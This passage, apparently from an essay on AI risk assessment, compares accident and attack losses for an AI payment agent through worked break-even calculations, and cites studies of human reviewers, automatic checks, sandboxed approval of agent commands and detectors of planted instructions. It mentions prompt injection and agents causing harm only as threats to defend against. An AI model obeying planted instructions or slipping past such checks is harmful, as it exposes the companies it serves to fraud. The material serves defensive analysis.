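The accident figure is 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $10,000, and the attack figure is 0.3 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $6 million. Dividing the first by the second gives a break-even rate of one attempt in 600 years.

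Across 100 similar companies, that rate would mean one attempt every six years. Attempted fraud against companies that make large payments is far more common, but most of it is much cruder than the attack in the table. The owner should therefore count only attempts by people who could pass the check 30% of the time. If she thinks even a few of the 100 companies face such a person in any ten years, attacks matter more than accidents here.

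The answer changes with the assumptions about the attacker:

| Assumption | Expected loss per attempt | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $6 million | 1 in 600 years |
| The safeguards together resist attackers ten times better | $600,000 | 1 in 60 years |
| One trick beats both safeguards | $12 million | 1 in 1,200 years |
| The attacker gets ten independent tries | $32 million | 1 in 3,200 years |

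In the third row, a forged contract that passes the check always satisfies the reviewer, so the attacker's chance is 30% instead of 15%. The last row counts all ten tries as one attempt.

Accidents can also get past both safeguards at once. A reviewer who knows that the check has approved an order may examine it less carefully. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, he would miss 52.5% of the wrong orders that reach him instead of 5%. Accidents would then cost $105,000 a year, and the break-even rate would be one attempt in 57 years. An analyst who allows for a shared weakness only on the attack side will therefore give attacks too much weight.

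Some data exist on how a person and an automatic check overlap. Anthropic had a research vendor show each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The published counts also show how much the testers would have added to the check. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of these (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. So the testers did worse on the commands where the company most needed them. Putting them behind the check would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their misses had been independent of the check's, the share would have fallen to 9.5%.

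Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who reviews three large payments a day may well be more careful than a programmer approving their fiftieth command. Still, the company in the example should test whether its reviewer misses only 1 wrong order in 20.

The break-even rate can also be written as a product of ratios:

*n*\* = 2 × (10 / 40) × (0.01 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.5) = 1/600

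The 2 is the number of wrong orders a year, the first bracket is the ratio of the two losses, and the other brackets are the ratios of the miss rates for wrong and forged orders, one for the check and one for the reviewer. A safeguard affects the relative weight of accidents and attacks only through its miss-rate ratio. If the reviewer missed 86% of both wrong and forged orders, his bracket would equal 1, and the break-even rate would be one attempt in 60 years. The rate would be the same if he missed 5% of both, although the company would lose far less money.

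The ratio between the check's two miss rates matters just as much. In the example, the check is 30 times as likely to miss an attack as a mistake. In Anthropic's first published figures, 17% for overreach and 5.7% for synthetic theft, a mistake is about three times as likely to be missed as an attack. With that ratio, the break-even rate would be one attempt in about seven years. Those figures come from a coding agent and an undemanding attacker, so they don't belong in this company's model, but they show how much the break-even rate can change when an owner guesses one miss rate from the other.

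### Measures that help against both causes

The owner can now compare improvements by how each affects both kinds of loss. Suppose she is considering three. She could train the check on more examples of ordinary mistakes, so that it misses only 1 in 1,000. She could add a filter for planted instructions, which halves the attacker's chance of passing the check. Or she could ask the bank for a limit the agent cannot change, which reduces the loss from either cause to $2 million.

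| Measure | Accident loss per year | Attack loss per attempt | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $6 million | 1 in 600 years |
| Better training on mistakes | $1,000 | $6 million | 1 in 6,000 years |
| Filter for planted instructions | $10,000 | $3 million | 1 in 300 years |
| Bank limit | $2,000 | $300,000 | 1 in 150 years |

The limit reduces losses from both accidents and attacks more than the filter does, so if it costs no more, she should prefer it however often attacks happen. Compared with the training, the limit saves $1,000 a year less in accident losses but $5.7 million more per attempted attack. At equal cost, the limit is the better choice if attempts come more often than once in 5,700 years, and few owners would be confident that attempts are rarer than that. The limit's cost must include the extra work of making genuine payments above it in some other way.

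Better training makes the company safer, but it removes only accident losses, so attacks make up a larger share of the losses that remain. The break-even column therefore does not measure safety, and balancing accident and attack losses would be the wrong goal for an owner.

The bank limit works against both causes because it doesn't depend on the agent or on why the order is wrong. Koelemij asks for the same arrangement in plants that use AI. The AI may advise and optimise, but it should not be able to change emergency shutdown settings or bypass a safeguard. In his view, risk comes from combining an AI system's capability with the authority to act. A company can control that authority even when it can't predict the system's behaviour.

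Checking the effects of an action can also help against both accidents and attacks. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a safeguard that runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of the project, reports the changes to a second AI model, and keeps them only if that model approves. They tested it on the SABER tasks that need only typed commands, which include planted instructions, agents' mistakes and requests that the files show to be dangerous. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate was between 14.8% and 18.8% with five safeguards that read only the text of a request or command, and 6.7% with the new one.

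The safeguard also caused little disruption in a second test, where it blocked 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones. The same approving model blocked 61.8% of them when it couldn't see their effects. Wu and colleagues point out that neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to the safeguard, so the comparison is more reliable for mistakes than for determined attacks.

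A company can hold a bank transfer for review, since it can't try one out and then undo it. Showing the reviewer the name on the receiving account and the balance that would remain, instead of the agent's own summary, would help him notice both a misread invoice and a forged one.

Measures aimed only at attacks can make accidents worse, as the lock on the valve room did. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that different detectors of planted instructions flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless material. One detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but, in one test, 30.1% of the harmless outputs that agents received from their tools, which was enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. A company that had tested this detector only on web pages would have expected almost no false alarms.

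Suppose the filter in the payment example sends the reviewer so many false alarms that he misses three times as many wrong orders. Accidents then cost $30,000 a year instead of $10,000. Even if the attacker's chance of getting past the tired reviewer stays the same, the filter is worth having only if attempts come more often than once in 150 years, before counting its price. Other detectors in the study raised hardly any false alarms, so the owner may be able to avoid this problem, but she also has to find out how many attacks they catch.

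### Where the example stops working

The payment agent has one job and a short list of end states, and its losses are measured in dollars. A general assistant that also writes software, answers customers and books travel would need a separate analysis for each use, with its own error rates, safeguards and attackers. Khlaaf considers a risk assessment of a general model intractable for this reason. A company can restrict what its own assistant does and analyse the remaining uses. The developer of the underlying model can't do this for every customer, because it doesn't know what each of them will use the model for.

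An accident estimate for an AI agent may also be out of date before the company has enough experience to check it, because models change often. If the supplier replaces the payment agent's model every three months, two wrong orders a year average half a wrong order per model. The company therefore has to test its check with planted errors, and the check would have to catch about 300 in a row for the company to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. The company should repeat the test after each change of model. Koelemij makes the same point about plants, where changes in data, equipment or business aims can also invalidate an earlier test.

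The example also treats the company in isolation. If 1,000 companies use the same agent, accidents should cause about one $10 million loss a year among them. An attacker who finds a trick that works on the agent could use it on all of them within days. If the trick has a 15% chance of working on every company and otherwise works on none, the expected loss is still $6 million per company attacked, but the total loss is either zero or $40 billion. Adding up 1,000 separate analyses would give the right average but would not show that all the companies could suffer losses at once.

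Some harm to society has no fixed boundary. The harm from a wrong payment is complete when the money leaves, but false information spreads, changes what people do and mixes with other causes. In a reactor analysis, the top event of the fault tree determines where the analysis stops. For false information, the analyst has to decide how far to follow the harm and choose an end date, and that choice can reverse the comparison between accidents and misuse. Suppose an AI system's accidental falsehoods do $10 million of damage in their first month and are then forgotten, while a disinformation campaign using the same system does $2 million of damage a month for a year. After one month, accidents have done five times as much damage as misuse, but after a year, misuse has done 2.4 times as much as accidents.
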